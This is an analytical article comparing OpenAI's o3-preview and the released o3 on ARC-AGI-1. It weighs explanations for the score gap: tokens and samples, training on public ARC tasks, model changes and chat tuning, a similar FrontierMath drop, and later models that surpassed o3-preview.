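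ARC Prize's April table gives o3's costs at low and medium effort only for ARC-AGI-2. At the old price, those costs correspond to about 30,000 and 63,000 tokens per task. At high effort, o3 used about 60% as many tokens on ARC-AGI-1 as on ARC-AGI-2. Applying that ratio to low and medium effort gives rough estimates of o3's token use on ARC-AGI-1.

| Run on ARC-AGI-1 | Tokens per task | Score |
|---|---|---|
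| Released o3, low effort | about 18,000 | 41% |
| Released o3, medium effort | about 38,000 | 53% |
| Released o3, high effort | at most 62,500 | 60.8% |
| o3-preview, 6 samples | 335,000 | 75.7% |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 57 million | 87.5% |

The Decoder therefore compared two runs whose token use differed about eighteenfold. Even at high effort, the released o3 used less than a fifth as many tokens as o3-preview in its "low compute" run. High effort is still the closest match, and using it reduces the score gap from 35 points to 15. The standard error on the 15-point gap is roughly 6.5 points or less, so the gap is probably not due to chance.

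The five scores rise with token use along a single flattening curve, as if they all came from one model, so compute could in principle explain the entire gap. But the released o3 used its extra tokens to reason for longer, gaining 20 points from low to high effort, while o3-preview used its extra tokens to make more attempts, gaining its last 12 points.

The length of a single attempt may not have differed much between the two models. The rules allow two attempts per test input. If ARC Prize requested these separately, the released o3 wrote at most about 31,000 tokens per attempt at high effort, or fewer on tasks with several test inputs. o3-preview averaged about 56,000 tokens per sample, but that average would be 28,000 if ARC Prize ran 6 samples for each of the two attempts.

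The December response times add another uncertainty. If each sample was one continuous chain of 56,000 tokens, o3-preview wrote about 70 tokens a second in the larger run and about 720 in the smaller one. Either the two times are not comparable or a sample was more complicated than a single chain.

On these estimates, the clearest difference in compute is the number of attempts. Taking the most common answer helps on tasks where the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, but not on tasks where it usually makes the same mistake. o3-preview gained 12 points when it went from 6 to 1,024 samples, or about 1.6 points per doubling. At that rate, going from the released model's two attempts to six would add only two or three points. The gain could be several times larger, because the first few extra samples usually help more than later ones, but it would have to be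 about six times larger to close the gap.

o3-pro provides some weak evidence on this point, since it may run several attempts in parallel and still scored no higher than ordinary o3. Repeated sampling probably explains part of the 15 points and not all of them.

Testing this would cost only about $600, at $0.25 per attempt for six runs of the released o3 on each of the 400 public evaluation tasks. Taking the most common answers would give a score to compare with o3-preview's 82.8% on the same tasks.

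OpenAI told ARC Prize that the level of compute it had used for o3-preview was not available in the released o3. Customers can get more samples by sending the same prompt again, but they can't reproduce any additional computation within a sample or OpenAI's undisclosed method of combining the answers.

### Training on ARC tasks

ARC Prize has described o3-preview's training data in two ways. In December it wrote that OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training set, or 300 of 400 tasks. In April it changed this to "75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", and The Decoder repeated the broader wording.

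Taken literally, the April version means that o3-preview was trained on 750 of the benchmark's 1,000 tasks. If OpenAI had no access to the unpublished tasks, those 750 would have to include at least 350 of the 400 public evaluation tasks. o3-preview's scores on that set would then mostly measure performance on tasks it had trained on.

The April wording is probably imprecise. The December post names the public training set in its opening and in a note about the training. o3-preview also failed about 34 tasks in the public evaluation set even with 1,024 samples, which would be surprising if it had trained on nearly all of that set. The headline scores come from the semi-private tasks, which are not part of the public training set.

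Training on 300 puzzles could still help with new ones. The model could get used to reading grids as digits and learn the kinds of rule the designers tend to use, such as completing a symmetrical pattern or moving objects until they touch. The effect might be larger if OpenAI used the puzzles in reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving practice problems correctly. OpenAI has not said at what stage of training it used them.

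Within days of the December announcement, people were arguing publicly about whether this counted as special preparation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, accepted that the test followed the benchmark's rules and that such training was common in the field. But he objected that viewers of the announcement could easily have thought the model had seen only a few examples, as a person would, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had added to the confusion by suggesting that the company had not targeted the benchmark. Marcus also complained that the charts left out a system from MIT that scored about halfway between o1 and o3, which made the advance look bigger.

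Some readers saw the 75% as a sign that OpenAI had prepared for ARC. Holding back a quarter of the tasks is a normal way to check whether training on the rest is working, so OpenAI may have been tracking its progress on ARC.

OpenAI employees replied that the ARC tasks were a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that the company had not further fine-tuned the final model for this kind of puzzle. The rules also support OpenAI's position. Chollet and colleagues describe the public training tasks as a way for solvers to learn the format and the basic concepts that the puzzles assume. Competition entrants also train on them, often adding many synthetic puzzles.

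The two sides disagree more about what the score should measure than about the facts. o3-preview solved new puzzles whose rules it had to infer, so its result can't be simple memorisation. But as far as ARC Prize knew, GPT-4o and other general models had no comparable training, which makes o3-preview's lead over them harder to interpret.

Specialised training can raise scores on this benchmark considerably. Chollet and colleagues report that the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters and no general pretraining, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. That is higher than the released o3's score at low effort, though the two may not have been tested on the same tasks. The small network was trained only on these puzzles, whereas OpenAI mixed 300 of them into a huge amount of other material, so o3-preview probably benefited much less, but it could still have gained several points.

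The obvious way to settle this was to test an o3-preview that had not trained on ARC tasks. The scientist Adan Becerra suggested it at the time, and Chollet publicly agreed, according to Marcus. ARC Prize wrote in December that it had not yet tested such a model, and it has published no result since.

The released o3 is a poor substitute because it differs from o3-preview in four other ways. Also, although OpenAI did not train it directly on the ARC tasks, ARC Prize thinks it likely had some indirect exposure, because people have copied and discussed the public puzzles widely online.

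### The model, images and product tuning

ARC Prize says only that the released o3 "uses a different model". The Decoder reports that OpenAI described the released model as smaller overall, with a different architecture. Smaller models are generally cheaper to run and somewhat less capable, so the smaller size could explain a lower score at the same number of tokens.

The Decoder's claim about size may come from misreading a statement about computing power as a description of the model itself. *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025), for example, refers to smaller compute tiers, meaning that the released model gets less computing power at each setting. OpenAI has not published the size of either model, and their sizes can't be inferred from prices because OpenAI never sold o3-preview.

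The training data gives a better reason to think that the models differ substantially. OpenAI can't easily remove 300 puzzles from a model that has already learned from them. If its statements about both models are accurate, OpenAI must have trained the released o3 separately or built it from a version not yet trained on the ARC tasks, rather than simply tuning o3-preview for chat. We can't infer from either possibility which model was better at reasoning.

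Image input is the least convincing of the five explanations. Training a model on pictures could take some of its capacity away from text or improve its grasp of shapes and positions. The released o3 received the puzzles as digits, not images. Nobody has published a comparison of o3 with and without image training. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini describes models that crop and transform images, search the web and run Python while they reason. If ARC Prize tested o3 without these tools, the model could not use some of the methods OpenAI had trained it to use.

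Tuning for chat could lower the score more directly. Customers prefer quick answers, and a model that learns to stop reasoning sooner will leave some hard puzzles unsolved. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released o3 for real-world use, and Gülen reports that OpenAI had tuned it for speed. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had to make major reductions to o3-preview for the chat version. OpenAI had not commented on that report.

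This explanation overlaps with the one about compute. If tuning shortened the model's reasoning, the lower token counts already include part of the tuning's effect. ARC Prize also said that the tuning brought different strengths as well as weaknesses.

### The same pattern on FrontierMath

The released o3 also fell short of the score OpenAI had announced on FrontierMath, a collection of original, very difficult math problems from the research institute Epoch AI. OpenAI had claimed in December that o3 could solve 25% of them. Epoch AI published its own test of the released model on 18 April 2025, and o3 scored about 10%, Crouse reported for TechRepublic.

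Training on ARC puzzles is very unlikely to have produced the 25% score. If the two drops share a cause, it is more likely to be compute or the change of model. But Epoch AI tested a different selection of problems than OpenAI did, which may also have affected the score.

OpenAI's December announcement also contained two FrontierMath scores for o3, one of about 10% or less and one of at least 25%. The company did not explain the difference, but the higher score could have come from more compute or access to tools. The released o3 roughly matched the lower score. The apparent decline may therefore come from comparing an ordinary run with a much more expensive one, as with the 76% and 41% scores on ARC-AGI-1.

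FrontierMath is also imperfect evidence. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Access doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems, but it raises the same kind of question as the ARC training tasks. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Those errors affect the absolute scores from both tests, but they would explain the gap only if they were much more common in one test's problems than in the other's.

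### When released models caught up

For most of 2025, no model on sale matched o3-preview on ARC-AGI-1. After OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August, The Decoder listed it at 65.7% for $0.51 a task. xAI's Grok 4 scored about 68% for about $1. GPT-5 cost almost the same as the released o3 at high effort and scored five points higher, but still ten points lower than o3-preview with 6 samples.

A released model first passed 75.7% between then and December. The most likely candidates are Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. ARC Prize (2025) lists Gemini 3 Pro at 31% on ARC-AGI-2 for $0.81 a task and Opus 4.5 at 37.6% for $2.20, while GPT-5 scored 9.9%. Since both models were so far ahead of GPT-5 on the harder benchmark, they probably scored close to or above o3-preview's smaller run on ARC-AGI-1.

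GPT-5.2 Pro appears to have been the first released model to beat o3-preview's 87.5%, scoring 90.5% at $11.64 a task in December 2025. ARC Prize calculated a 390-fold gain in efficiency, but much of that comes from no longer making 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. o3-preview's 6-sample run cost about $27 a task, only a little more than twice as much as GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 15 points higher.

The top scores on ARC-AGI-1 are now close to the maximum. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 98.5% each. Some smaller models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 94.5% and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 89%, have also beaten o3-preview's best score.

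These results show that a model on general sale can reach o3-preview's level without its enormous number of samples, but not that it can do so without having learned from ARC puzzles. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize noticed that the model called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning. Those are the correct ARC colours, but the prompt had mentioned neither colours nor ARC. ARC Prize concluded that the model had learned from a good deal of ARC data and that this was helping models on both benchmarks. It could not measure how much it helped or tell whether the companies had done this on purpose.
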